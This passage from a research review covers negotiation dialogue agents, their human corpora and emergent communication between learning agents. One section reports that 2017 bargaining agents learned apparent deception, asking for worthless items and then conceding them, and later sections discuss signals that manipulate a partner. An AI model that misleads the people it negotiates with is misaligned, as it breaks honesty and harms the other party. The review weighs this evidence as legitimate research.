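Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced the problem to the frozen partner. About 80 per cent of the recorded dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whatever the terms. In one example, the agents had to divide two books, one hat and three balls. The hat was worth 7 points to the frozen partner, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The learner asked for the balls and the hat, and the partner replied "deal". The partner was left with only the books and scored zero, the same as if it had refused. The learner scored 8, so training reinforced the demand.

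The planning method has the same weakness, because the agent simulates its partner with a model trained on the same dialogues. An agent that combines reward training with planning can therefore exploit the same mistake both while it learns and while it chooses each message.

To test this explanation, Chawla and colleagues reran the 2017 procedure with different partners and different rewards. Some agents were trained on their own score alone, and others on a "fair" reward, which was their own score minus three quarters of the gap between the two scores. Under the fair reward, a deal that gives the agent 10 and its partner 6 is worth 7. Each agent trained against a frozen partner, which was the imitation model, an agent already trained on its own score, or an agent already trained on the fair reward. Any conversation that reached 20 messages ended with zero for both sides. About 100 people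 then bargained with each of the six agents.

| What the agent learned from | Frozen partner in training | Agent's score | Human's score | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 19.8% |
| Own score | Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24.4% |
| Own score | Selfish agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.7% |
| Fair reward | Imitation model | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.2% |
| Fair reward | Fair agent | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0% |
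| Fair reward | Selfish agent | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2% |

Among the agents that learned from their own score, those trained with an accommodating partner failed to reach a deal more often than the others. The agent trained against an uncompromising partner failed half as often as the standard agent. Two stubborn agents repeat their demands until the conversation runs out and both get zero, so the agent in training learns that conceding something scores more than holding out. This agent's human partners also scored about 1.5 points more than those of the standard agent. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so training against an uncompromising partner mainly helped the humans who negotiated with the agent.

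The fair reward also kept failures low, whichever partner the agent had trained with. People were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. These results support the explanation that the partner was at fault, and they show that reward training can produce an agent that makes more deals with people than the 2017 agent did.

The partner can also fail when reward training leads the learner to try moves that are missing from the human data, as Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. The partner has not learned how to respond to these moves, so it neither rewards good ones nor punishes bad ones. In their experiments, the learner ended up repeatedly making the same unfair proposals.

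Their remedy was to keep updating the partner. Whenever the learner made a move to which the partner assigned a very low probability, an "expert" model trained on the full 2017 corpus took over the partner's side and finished the conversation, and the partner then trained on the result. The other agents had started from a deliberately poor selection of that corpus. All of them exchanged formal moves such as "propose" and "insist" instead of sentences.

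Kwon and colleagues then had 101 people negotiate with each agent. The agent with the updated partner made more Pareto-optimal deals than the one trained on reward alone, and did better relative to its human partners than the one that alternated reward with imitation. Even the expert scored less on average than the people it faced. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people bargain harder than the 2017 data suggest. They attribute this to how researchers collect such data, since anonymous workers who will never meet again have a reason to settle quickly and move on to the next task. Another possible explanation is that the agents copy people imperfectly, and so would probably lose even to people who bargained no harder than those in the data.

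### Asking for things it did not want

Some of the 2017 agents' successes involved apparent deception. In one game, the full system and a human divided four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the system, and the books and the ball were worth nothing to it. To the human, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The system offered the human the ball and asked for everything else. The human refused, saying that the ball was not worth enough. The system then said that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest, and the human accepted. The system scored 10 and the human 6.

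The agent had no use for the books or the ball, so the two sides disagreed only over the hats. A human who knew this could have held out for one hat, which would have given the human 8 points and the agent 5. The agent avoided this by first claiming the books and then giving them up, a use of what Gratch and colleagues call "invented" value.

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of this kind and concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". People in the recorded dialogues were generally honest, so the imitation model gives a misleading message a low probability. But the planning step then ranks the candidate messages by simulated score, and it could select a misleading one because neither the score nor the reward depends on whether a message is true.

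It is less clear that the agent was deceiving anyone in the full sense. Lewis and colleagues note that deceit requires forming a hypothesis about what the other side believes. The agent in the example never stated a false value. It asked for more than it wanted, as human bargainers often do, and it could have learned this from the recorded dialogues. A network that used its own values poorly would also sometimes ask for worthless items by mistake. Separating these possibilities would require knowing how often each agent asked for worthless items and whether it did better in those games, but the paper gives examples instead of this comparison.

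*What's to know?* (2018) describes another agent, trained on the same task, that behaved similarly. It got its way by repeating the same proposal, and sometimes offered its partner an option that gave "a false sense of control". Because the training method was different, the similarity adds to the evidence that the behaviour comes from the game and the reward.

### What the agents' words meant

The 2017 agents' words were linked to the game because the network learned to predict deals from dialogues and to write messages that depended on the items and their values. Strangers understood the agents well enough to reach matching deals in most games, and few appeared to realise they were talking to a machine.

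Much of this fluency came from repeating the training data. When the imitation model played itself, 76 per cent of its messages appeared there word for word. People also repeat many sentences in conversations about books, hats and balls, so some overlap is expected. Lewis and colleagues read the remaining messages and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English sentences on their own. The 76 per cent figure does not cover the agents trained on reward.

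Reward training made the agent's wording slightly less like people's. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the words people actually wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test dialogues. Lewis and colleagues caution that this need not mean worse English, because an agent with a different strategy will also say different things.

A clearer failure was that the full system often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the recorded dialogues, messages beginning with "I agree" usually come at the end, and the other person rarely replies with further bargaining. A model trained on these dialogues would therefore predict that an offer beginning with "I agree" will be accepted. The system had not learned that the words commit the speaker to the offer already on the table.

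The same habit damages conversational grounding, because a message that accepts one division and proposes another can lead the two sides to enter conflicting divisions. The agreement rates do not separate these conflicts from refusals, and the paper does not report how many games failed because of misunderstandings.

### What later human corpora added

The 2017 dialogues contain little besides offers such as "i need the book and the balls you can have the hat". Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) argue in *CaSiNo* that this is because the items are arbitrary, so players have no reason to want a hat except the points.

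For their own corpus, they cast the players as neighbours at a campsite who had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player received a random ranking of the three goods and wrote down reasons for it from their own experience of camping. A package of the top-ranked good was worth 5 points, the second 4 and the third 3. Before negotiating, the players watched a video tutorial that advised them to open with high offers, discuss their preferences and give reasons. The corpus contains 1,030 dialogues, which average 11.6 messages of about 22 words or punctuation marks each.

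In one of these dialogues, a player who wanted water most told their partner that their own group did not care much for fires. The partner later cited the remark when asking for all the firewood. The player who made the remark ended with 19 points and the partner with 22, for a total of 41 out of a possible 42. The candid remark helped them find a good trade, but the partner got more out of it.

Chawla and colleagues also labelled the strategies in 396 of the dialogues. Small talk and admitting that one did not need an item were associated with higher satisfaction. Appeals to fairness, or to the needs of others such as children on the trip, were associated with lower scores on both sides. These are correlations, and people may complain that an offer is unfair because the negotiation is already going badly.

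Yamaguchi, Iwasa and Fujita (2021) studied a harder bargaining problem in *Dialogue Act-based Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues*. They collected 2,639 dialogues in which a recruiter and a job applicant negotiate pay, days off, position, company and workplace. The value of a company depends partly on the position, so players cannot settle each issue separately. An average scenario has 9,920 possible deals, compared with 22.5 in the 2017 game. Only 13.4 per cent of the agreements were Pareto-optimal, against 75.0 per cent in their version of the 2017 data. But Pareto-optimal deals made up less than 1 per cent of the possible deals in the job interview and 18 per cent in the 2017 game. So although the job-interview players left more value unclaimed than the 2017 players, they did better relative to picking a deal at random.

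Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recorded disputes for *KODIS*, in which the parties' existing relationship has gone wrong. A buyer says they received the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew, and the seller insists it was the right one. They argue over a refund, an apology and the bad reviews they have posted about each other. The 4,061 participants came from over 75 countries and divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they valued each one, whereas earlier studies had assigned the values. About 18 per cent of the disputes ended with someone walking away, although this cost the participants part of their bonus. In those disputes, sellers tended to respond to the buyer's anger with anger, and the buyer then became angrier.

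| Corpus | Size | What the parties negotiate over | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal (2017) | 5,808 dialogues | Books, hats and balls | 19.9% |
| CaSiNo (2021) | 1,030 dialogues | Food, water and firewood | 3.5% |
| Job Interview (2021) | 2,639 dialogues | Pay, days off, position, company and workplace | 7.1% |
| KODIS (2025) | 4,061 participants | Refund, reviews and apology | 18% |

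CaSiNo's conversations are richer, but only about 36 of them ended without a deal. If the 2017 data contained too few refusals to teach a simulated partner when to walk away, one trained to imitate CaSiNo would have even fewer to learn from. KODIS has more refusals, but they come from people who are angry about past events, and an angry seller may be a poor model of someone deciding whether to accept an offer of hats.

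### What a small corpus can and cannot teach

These corpora are tiny by the standards of language models. The 2017 dialogues contain about 290,000 words, and CaSiNo is slightly smaller. Lewis and colleagues trained their network from scratch, so it learned English only from conversations about dividing books, hats and balls. They replaced every word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a single "unknown" marker.

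Recorded negotiations contain enough examples to learn how people phrase offers and acceptances, which occur thousands of times, but too few to learn moves that people make rarely. Chawla and colleagues tested this on CaSiNo by training BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, to recognise negotiation strategies. They scored it from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 81.6 on small talk, which had 1,054 labelled examples, but 16.4 on messages in which a player admits not needing an item, which had 196. The second score rose to 46.2 when they first trained the model on the unlabelled dialogues, then trained it on all the strategies together, with every message that contained a strategy duplicated.

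A small corpus also can't supply the knowledge that people bring to a conversation. A reader has to know that running makes people thirsty to understand that a camper who says "We like to go on runs" is asking for water. The 2017 game avoids this problem because its items have no uses. Any agent that negotiates about real goods needs language from outside the negotiation data, so developers now start from large language models, some of which they train further on the 2017 dialogues.

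The human corpora are now also used to evaluate systems that learned their language from other sources. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compares language-model agents with 248 human conversations from KODIS. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) includes CaSiNo and the 2017 dialogues in its test data. Some newer data come from people with more training and a stronger incentive to do well. *PieArena* (2026) recorded students on negotiation courses at an American business school, but its human comparison on a case with several issues uses only 23 pairs.

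Another way to get more data is to have a language model write the dialogues. *PRISMA* (2026) introduces two such datasets, covering job interviews and campsite supplies, generated with ChatGPT from 12 strategies for handling emotions. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it lets researchers include the rare moves they want. But a model trained on these dialogues learns to imitate another model's output, including any errors in how it portrays people negotiating.

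The human data are narrow too. Zhan and colleagues observe that most negotiation corpora come from paid volunteers playing roles, are in English and involve two parties. They suggest recording business meetings and phone calls instead. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) calls the 2017 corpus foundational but finds the available bargaining data less diverse and complex than real negotiations.

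### How far the skill carried

The 2017 agents handled new scenarios well. They were tested on item pools and values that did not appear in their training, and the full system made Pareto-optimal deals with people more often than people did with each other. However, the test was fairly easy, because an average game had 22.5 possible divisions and a random one would be Pareto-optimal almost one time in five.

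The agents had much more trouble with new partners. People could understand the agents' messages, but the agents bargained less successfully with people than with the imitation model. The full system outscored the imitation model by 4.1 points but outscored people by only 0.4. Even these people resembled those in the training data, since both groups were Mechanical Turk workers.

It is uncertain how much a wider range of partners would matter, but Hale and colleagues provide a hint. They used a language model to rate the emotions in each message and used these ratings to predict how satisfied the participants were afterwards. A predictor fitted to disputes between Americans explained 24 per cent of the variation in satisfaction in other American disputes, 21 per cent in Canadian ones, 14 per cent in Mexican ones and 5 per cent in South African ones. Emotions may work differently in different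 countries, or the language model may rate them less accurately outside the United States. Either would be a problem for an agent that learned to negotiate from one country's workers.

There is less evidence about new games. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, found that the 2017 dialogues could help a model with the campsite game. The model read part of a conversation and ranked the items by how much the other player wanted them. To adapt the 2017 dialogues, the researchers replaced books, hats and balls in the text with food, water and firewood, matching the items at random. Trained on these and on artificial dialogues built from the campers' stated reasons, the model performed well even when it had seen few or no real campsite dialogues.

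This worked because players in both games divide three kinds of goods, and asking for more of something usually means valuing it. The researchers had to notice this similarity and make the substitution themselves. The model also only had to read a negotiation, which is easier than taking part in one. None of these experiments trained an agent to bargain in one game and then had it bargain with people in another, although Lewis and colleagues had named that as a goal in 2017.

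## Experiments in which agents learned to negotiate only from each other

When an agent trained on human dialogue says something useful, it is hard to tell whether it does so because the sentence helps it score or because people said such things in the recordings. Cao and colleagues removed the second possibility by using agents that never saw a human negotiation. Any information the agents' symbols carried had to come from the payoffs and the learning process. The design is therefore a good test of which incentives support signalling, and researchers have since varied the incentives to see when signals appear.

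### Three decisions at every turn

At each turn, an agent receives the item pool, its own values and the partner's last string of symbols. It also receives the partner's last proposal, unless the experimenters hide it. Recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time, turn each of these into a list of numbers, and another layer merges the lists into one summary. Three parts of the network, called policies, then use the summary to act:

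- The termination policy decides whether to accept the partner's last proposal, which ends the game.
- The utterance policy writes a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11.
- The proposal policy chooses how many units of each item the agent would keep, from 0 to 5.

The symbol channel had plenty of room for an agent to state its three values exactly. They can take 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations, which three symbols are enough to distinguish.

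Suppose agent A proposes to keep *p* units of an item, the pool holds *q* units, and agent B accepts. Adding up over the three items,

A's score = Σ (A's value × *p*)

B's score = Σ (B's value × (*q* − *p*))

The symbols do not appear in either reward formula, so they are cheap talk. A self-interested agent learns from its own reward, and a prosocial agent learns from the sum of both agents' rewards.

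The random length of 4 to 10 turns weakens the last-minute ultimatum. An agent that waits until turn nine to make its demand needs the game to last all ten turns. If the seven possible lengths were equally likely, the game would end too early six times out of seven.

### One score for every choice

Each agent learned with the REINFORCE rule. After a game, the rule changes the network's settings in proportion to

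(score − average score) × Σ gradient of [log *p*(accept or continue) + log *p*(symbols) + log *p*(proposal)]

where the sum runs over the agent's turns. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. One number therefore strengthens or weakens all three kinds of decision at once. Suppose an agent sends the string 7-7-2, proposes to keep the book and the hat, and scores 10 because its partner accepts. The rule makes the proposal more likely, and it also makes 7-7-2 more likely, even if the partner ignored the string. Only over many games do such accidents cancel out and leave whatever effect the symbols really have.

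Cao and colleagues trained their agents on 64 million games (500,000 batches of 128), about 11,000 times as many as the 5,808 human dialogues in Lewis and colleagues' corpus. Each of the two workers in a human dialogue earned $0.15, so at that rate 64 million games between people would have cost over $19 million.

The number of possible scenarios also makes memorisation unlikely. There are 216 possible pools and 1,331 possible sets of values for each agent, which gives about 383 million scenarios. The agents trained on at most a sixth of these, so most test games were new to them.

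### What the symbols added

Cao and colleagues measured success by joint reward, the sum of the two agents' scores divided by the highest sum possible in that game. The most revealing comparison is between agents that saw only each other's symbols and agents that saw neither each other's messages nor proposals.

| Agents or rule | Partner sees only symbols | Partner sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.75 | 0.77 |
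| Prosocial agents | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Calculated: any division that ignores the values | – | 0.73 |
| Calculated: proposer keeps items worth 6 or more to it | – | 0.93 |

The two calculated rows assume that each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. A unit is then worth 5 points on average to a given agent, and 6.82 points to whichever agent values it more. Agents who ignore the values when dividing the pool therefore collect on average 5 ÷ 6.82, or 73 per cent, of the maximum possible points, whether one agent takes everything or they split the pool at random.

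The self-interested agents did little better than this, with or without symbols. Their scores are what one would expect if the proposer kept nearly everything and the partner accepted because it had nothing to lose. Joint reward doesn't show how uneven such a deal is, because it measures only the total.

Prosocial agents can do well without communicating. Suppose the proposer keeps each item it values at 6 or more and gives away the rest, and the partner always accepts. The average unit then earns 6.36 points, which is 93 per cent of the maximum. The prosocial agents reached 95 per cent without seeing any messages. The decision to accept or continue may explain the difference, because a partner can learn something when the game continues.

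Symbols raised the prosocial agents' score by 4 points out of 100, which closed about four fifths of the gap to the maximum. In the earlier game with one book, one hat and three balls, the agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. Under the rule above, it would keep the book and give away the rest, and the two sides would earn 13 points together. If the partner could signal that the hat was worth only 1 point to it, the agent would keep the hat too, and the total would rise to the maximum of 16.

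According to Cao and colleagues, self-interested agents negotiated fairly when they could see each other's binding proposals, because an agent that can see a greedy offer can refuse it. The same agents, with the same rewards, failed to use non-binding messages.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Two later attempts at reproduction cast doubt on the prosocial agents' gain from symbols. *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), from the software company ASAPP's research group, is an unfinished reproduction based on the version of the paper then under review. Its prosocial agents scored about 0.83 with symbols alone and at least 0.90 with no communication, so symbols appeared to lower the score. They scored about 0.91 with visible proposals and about 0.96 with both channels. The symbols-only scores varied a lot between runs, and the no-communication score was still rising when training stopped.

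*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) made the second attempt and also could not reproduce the symbols-only result. Neither failure proves the original result wrong, since reinforcement learning with two learners can fail for many reasons. But the evidence that prosocial agents come to rely on symbols in this game is weaker than the original table suggests.

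ASAPP Research's results depended heavily on the entropy bonus, a small addition to the reward that keeps an agent's choices random so that it continues to try alternatives. With both channels open and a bonus of 0.5 on the decision to accept, self-interested agents got a joint reward of about 0.25. That is far below what a careless division would earn, so most of those games probably ended without a deal. Lowering the bonus to 0.05 and halving the one on proposals raised the joint reward to at least 0.80. A researcher who tried only the first setting might have concluded that self-interested agents cannot negotiate even with binding offers.

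### A community of ten and the use of name-tags

Cao and colleagues also placed an agent in a community of ten whose members differed in how prosocial they were, and gave each member an identifier. They found that being able to identify a partner could improve negotiation.

The payoffs suggest how name-tags could help an agent. A prosocial partner that keeps only items worth 6 or more gives away about 55 per cent of the units, so accepting its unseen proposal is worthwhile, while a self-interested partner that keeps everything gives away nothing. Name-tags let an agent accept the first partner's proposals and make counter-offers to the second. Without them, it has to treat the two alike, at least until their behaviour reveals the difference.

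The agents had no memory of earlier games, so a partner could not build or lose a reputation under its name-tag from one game to the next. Training linked each tag to how that partner usually behaved. An agent from outside the community would have a tag with no such link, and the experiment does not test what happens when one joins.

### A game with adjustable conflict

Cao and colleagues compared agents that cared only about their own score with agents that cared equally about both scores. Noukhovitch and colleagues wanted to study the range between these extremes. They noted that earlier machine-learning work had reported only failures when competing agents tried to learn to communicate with standard methods.

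In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019), agents exchanged messages before choosing actions in small games whose payoffs came from a table. When the table stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate under any of the tables tested, because each could adapt directly to what the other usually did. When the payoffs changed every round, each agent's messages became consistent with its actions, but this did not mean the messages were useful. For communication to be useful, agents need private information as well as suitable incentives, and in the negotiation game their hidden values provide that information.

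Noukhovitch and colleagues built a game in which they could set the degree of conflict exactly. The sender sees its target on a circle and sends a symbol to the receiver, which sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The sender loses one point for each degree between the chosen point and its target. The receiver loses points in the same way, but its target lies a fixed number of degrees further round, called the bias. At a bias of 0° the two have the same target, and at 180° moving the chosen point toward one target moves it equally far from the other.

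A receiver that ignores the symbols is on average 90° from any target, so both sides lose 90. The geometry gives the possible gains from talking:

| Bias | Sender's loss if the receiver learns the target exactly | Each side's loss if the receiver picks the midpoint | Joint loss that talk could save, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| 45° | 45 | 22.5 | 135 |
| 90° | 90 | 45 | 90 |
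| 120° | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 180° | 180 | 90 | 0 |

In the experiments, the amount of communication fell as the bias rose and became negligible from about 120°. At 120°, both sides could still have gained from communicating. If the receiver always went to the midpoint between the two targets, each would lose 60 instead of the 90 expected without communication. But once the receiver knows where the sender's target is, it does better by going to its own, so it has no reason to keep a promise to go to the midpoint. The sender would then lose 120. With such a receiver, the sender benefits from telling the truth only if the bias is below 90°.

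The circle is also a harder test than the line that Crawford and Sobel studied. On the line, a code made of ranges is stable if each range is longer than the one before it by four times the bias. On a circle, the last range borders the first, so the first would also have to be longer than the last, which is impossible at any bias above zero. If the agents communicated by dividing the circle into ranges, no fixed code could have been an equilibrium, and they probably exchanged information through a code that training kept changing.

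Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. A receiver that reacts to the symbols but loses more than 90 on average would do better to ignore them. In negotiation, an agent might similarly learn to send signals that lead its partner to accept bad deals, so showing that messages change a partner's behaviour does not show that the partner benefits from them.

### Changing how the negotiation ends

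Noukhovitch and colleagues later studied the same game as Cao and colleagues and concluded that communication emerges there only if both agents benefit from it. Under the original rule, a self-interested agent does not benefit, because its partner's proposals are hidden and the partner can demand everything regardless of what it seemed to promise with its symbols.

In their version, one agent hid its proposals, so it could influence its partner only through symbols, and a new rule governed how the game ended. With these changes, competing agents learned to communicate without being rewarded for each other's scores or trained with a special learning method.

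This undercuts the claim that language needs cooperation, at least if cooperation means caring about the partner's score. Each agent only has to gain from sending or using the messages. However, the 2021 paper plots its negotiation results without giving figures in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the 0.75 and 0.77 in Cao and colleagues' table. The result also concerns one altered rule and does not show how often ordinary bargaining rules would give both sides a reason to talk.

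### How two learners find a code

Even when the payoffs favour communication, agents still have to learn what the messages mean. Calvano and colleagues explain how a learner can escape from babbling when interests are aligned. Suppose the sender uses all messages equally often and the receiver always picks the middle of the scale, 0.5. By chance, the sender comes to rate message 7 slightly higher when the true state is 0.9, and sends it slightly more often in that state. The receiver learns to respond to 7 with a number just above 0.5. This response is better for the sender when the state is 0.9, so it sends 7 more often, and worse when the state is 0.1, so it switches to other messages. Each change makes the next one more rewarding, until 7 means "high".

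The process relies on the receiver noticing a very slight change in the sender's habits, as their receiver always does. In the negotiation game, the receiver has to learn the sender's strategy from noisy scores while its own proposals and acceptances are also changing, so a small accidental pattern may disappear before the receiver responds to it.

Even under the favourable assumptions, learning was slow and imperfect. The sender had only 21 possible states and 21 messages, yet each of the 1,000 simulations ran for up to 100 million rounds. Runs that began with babbling ended with 98.0 to 99.5 per cent of the possible benefit, and runs that began with complete honesty ended with 98.5 to 99.7 per cent. Complete honesty therefore did not last, even when it was in both sides' interest.

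Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let both sides of Crawford and Sobel's game learn from rewards. The two agents ended close to the most informative equilibrium, communicating about as much as theory allows at each level of conflict. A revised version of the paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that at intermediate levels of conflict the result matches either the best or the second-best equilibrium. In the second-best case, for instance, the sender's messages would distinguish two ranges where three are possible.

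Calvano and colleagues' biased sender, by contrast, faced a receiver that adapted at once, and the meanings of its messages never settled. In each state, the sender began using the message that had signaled the next higher state, so the message for the lowest state fell out of use except when the sender tried it at random. The receiver then treated that message as uninformative and responded with a value near 0.5. This suited the sender in the middle states, so it began using the message there, and the cycle continued.

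These simulations suggest that how fast each side adapts can matter as much as the incentives. When both learn from the same kind of feedback, they tend towards a fixed, coarse code. If one side keeps up with every change, more information can pass, but the symbols have no lasting meanings.

In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a sender that reduced its random experimentation very slowly nearly always became fully honest when the agents' interests were aligned. When their interests conflicted, the same schedule made the sender worse off. A designer who does not know how far two agents' interests diverge therefore cannot choose the best schedule in advance.

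### Work on mixed motives since 2024

Recent work has mostly changed the conditions under which agents exchange messages, rather than relying on agents to learn to trust non-binding symbols. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) argue that cooperation often fails because agents cannot make credible commitments. In their games, an agent can propose a plan for its future actions, and the agents can choose to commit to it. They learn what to propose and when to commit using the same general family of reward-based methods as Cao and colleagues. In difficult games with mixed motives, these agents learned faster and earned higher rewards than agents trained with competing methods.

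Their approach resembles the proposal channel in the 2018 game, but each agent decides whether to be bound. Cao and colleagues imposed the binding rule on the agents. Making commitment optional is useful because when an agent chooses to commit, its partner can infer something about what the agent expects to gain.

Another approach is to change the learning rule. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) makes an agent favour actions that benefit both sides when its past dealings with the partner have gone well. Its tests include a negotiation game. The method takes up a possibility that Cao and colleagues raised when they blamed their agents' lack of memory, which is that cooperation may depend on what partners can expect from each other over time.

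The structure of a population can also support cooperation. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song and Han (2026) simulated self-interested agents that could signal before playing a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents interacted within a network instead of meeting everyone at random. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that agents rarely try something new, but Song and Han found that free signals and the network together could sustain cooperation even when agents often acted at random. Because these agents follow simple rules, the result supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about neural networks that have to invent a code for dividing items.

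*Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025) addresses how signals first acquire meaning. In its "signification games", agents learn how to act on what they see in their environment, and some of them can then produce signals that the others cannot distinguish from real observations. For example, a signal that looks like food would trigger the response to food, so it would work before anyone had learned a code. The sender can use this to prompt an action that benefits both sides or only itself.

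A sender could also manipulate its partner in the negotiation game, but getting started is harder. A string such as 7-7-2 does not resemble a pepper or a cherry, and the partner is not already in the habit of responding to it. The sender has to teach the partner to respond, and a partner that expects to be misled has no reason to learn.

### Partners outside the training group

None of these experiments had agents negotiate with people. Cao and colleagues' agents could bargain over unfamiliar pools and values in new games, but their partners came from the same training process. Lewis and colleagues' agents lost much of their advantage when they moved from a simulated partner to people, even though the simulated partner and the people both used English. An agent that sends messages like 7-7-2 would be at a far greater disadvantage. A person could still bargain with it through the formal proposals,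 which have fixed meanings, but then its invented language would add nothing.

The strategies that agents learn from each other might not suit people either. A prosocial agent gives away whatever it values less and trusts its partner to do the same, so a self-interested person could easily exploit it. Self-interested agents have learned to expect partners that respond only to points, but Lewis and colleagues' human players often walked away from a stubborn opponent and accepted zero points. Agents trained only against each other won't encounter that behaviour, even in millions of games, unless one of them happens to learn it.

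Calvano and colleagues tested a simple way to keep a learned code readable. Their model has an obvious vocabulary, in which the message for 0.4 is "0.4". They gave the sender a small penalty for departing from it, or assumed that some receivers always took messages at face value. The same patterns of communication appeared, and the sender settled on the obvious vocabulary. In a negotiation, partners who already speak a human language would play the role of these literal-minded receivers. Calvano and colleagues plan experiments to test whether people can follow an adviser whose code keeps changing.

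## Tests of what the agents' invented messages mean

Nobody assigns a meaning to a string such as 7-7-2, so researchers have to infer one from how the agents use it. If meaning is a convention, as David Lewis argued, a symbol has a meaning when the sender uses it consistently and the receiver responds accordingly. Most tests check only part of this, so a code can pass one and fail the rest. Some check whether an outsider can predict private information from the symbols. Others check whether the receiver acts on the symbols, whether they still work in new combinations, or whether other agents use them the same way.

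### Predicting hidden values from the symbols

Cao and colleagues first counted symbols. In prosocial pairs that could exchange only symbols, the agent that moved first (agent A) sent strings that carried no information. Agent B used many different strings, a few often and most rarely, much as people use words. Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever items were in the pool.

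The researchers then trained a probe, a separate model that does not play the games, to predict hidden facts from the agents' messages. One recurrent network read all the messages from a game and another read the item pool. Nine simple classifiers used the outputs of both networks to predict agent A's three values, agent B's three values and the number of each item in the accepted proposal. The table shows how often the probe was right about a single item in games it was not trained on.

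| Probe's source | Agent A's values | Agent B's values | Accepted proposal | Proposal, from the item pool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested pairs | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Prosocial pairs | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Neither messages nor pool | 20% | 20% | 17% | – |

The probe scored 94 per cent for self-interested pairs, but it did just as well without the messages. These agents proposed to keep everything at every turn, so the proposal could be predicted from the pool alone. In prosocial pairs, the messages raised the probe's accuracy on proposals from 57 to 80 per cent. They revealed most of agent B's values and almost nothing about agent A's.

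The baseline for values is 20 per cent, but a fixed guess would be right only about 9 per cent of the time if the values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, as the paper describes. Cao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It applies to every pair, though, so it does not account for the difference between agent B's 81 per cent and the others' 21 to 26 per cent.

Cao and colleagues concluded that the prosocial agents had split into a speaker and a listener, although the rules gave them nearly identical roles. In their account, agent B shares its values, and agent A compares them with its own and proposes the best division. In one game the pool held four units of a first item, five of a second and one of a third, worth 1, 7 and 9 points per unit to agent A and 7, 0 and 10 to agent B. Agent A sent 3-3-3-3-3-3 and made a hidden proposal to keep the second and third items. Agent B replied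 6-6-6-4-7-4. Agent A sent its string of 3s again but gave up the third item in its new proposal, and the game ended.

Agent A's first proposal kept every item worth 6 or more to it, as an agent that knew nothing about its partner would. Its second proposal raised the joint score from 72 to 73, the maximum possible. Agent A could have learned that agent B valued the third item at 10 only from the string 6-6-6-4-7-4 or from agent B's letting the game continue. Prosocial pairs that used symbols took 3.7 turns on average, which fits a routine in which agent A opens, agent B signals, agent A proposes and agent B accepts.

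### Messages that are informative but ignored

A probe can't show that the partner uses the information, because the probe and the partner are different networks. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* therefore separates two conditions. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does.

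Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both can see a table of payoffs that changes every round. Agent 1 always sends the symbol 7 before choosing right and 3 before choosing left. An outsider who saw only the symbols could predict agent 1's choice every time. But agent 2 already knows from the table what agent 1 will choose, so it makes the same choice whichever symbol it receives.

Researchers often measure signalling with speaker consistency, which compares how often an action and a message occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

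speaker consistency = Σ *p*(action, message) × log [*p*(action, message) / (*p*(action) × *p*(message))]

If agent 1 goes left and right equally often, each matching pair of action and message has a probability of 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.25), or about 0.69, the highest possible with two actions. Random symbols would score 0.

In the simplest game that Lowe and colleagues tested, the agents' speaker consistency was 0.20. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before the partner saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, even though the messages could no longer help the agents. It was 0.17 even when the researchers did not train the part of the network that writes messages. It fell to 0.03 only when they gave each agent separate networks for acting and for writing messages.

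The shared network explains this. As an agent learns to choose well, its internal layers come to group situations by the action each one calls for. Any output connected to those layers, even an untrained one, will then tend to vary with the action. Cao and colleagues' agents also derived their symbols, proposals and acceptances from one shared summary, so a probe could in principle pick up an accidental correlation of this kind. But such a correlation is unlikely to explain agent B's 81 per cent, because the other agents in the table had the same design and the probe could barely predict their values.

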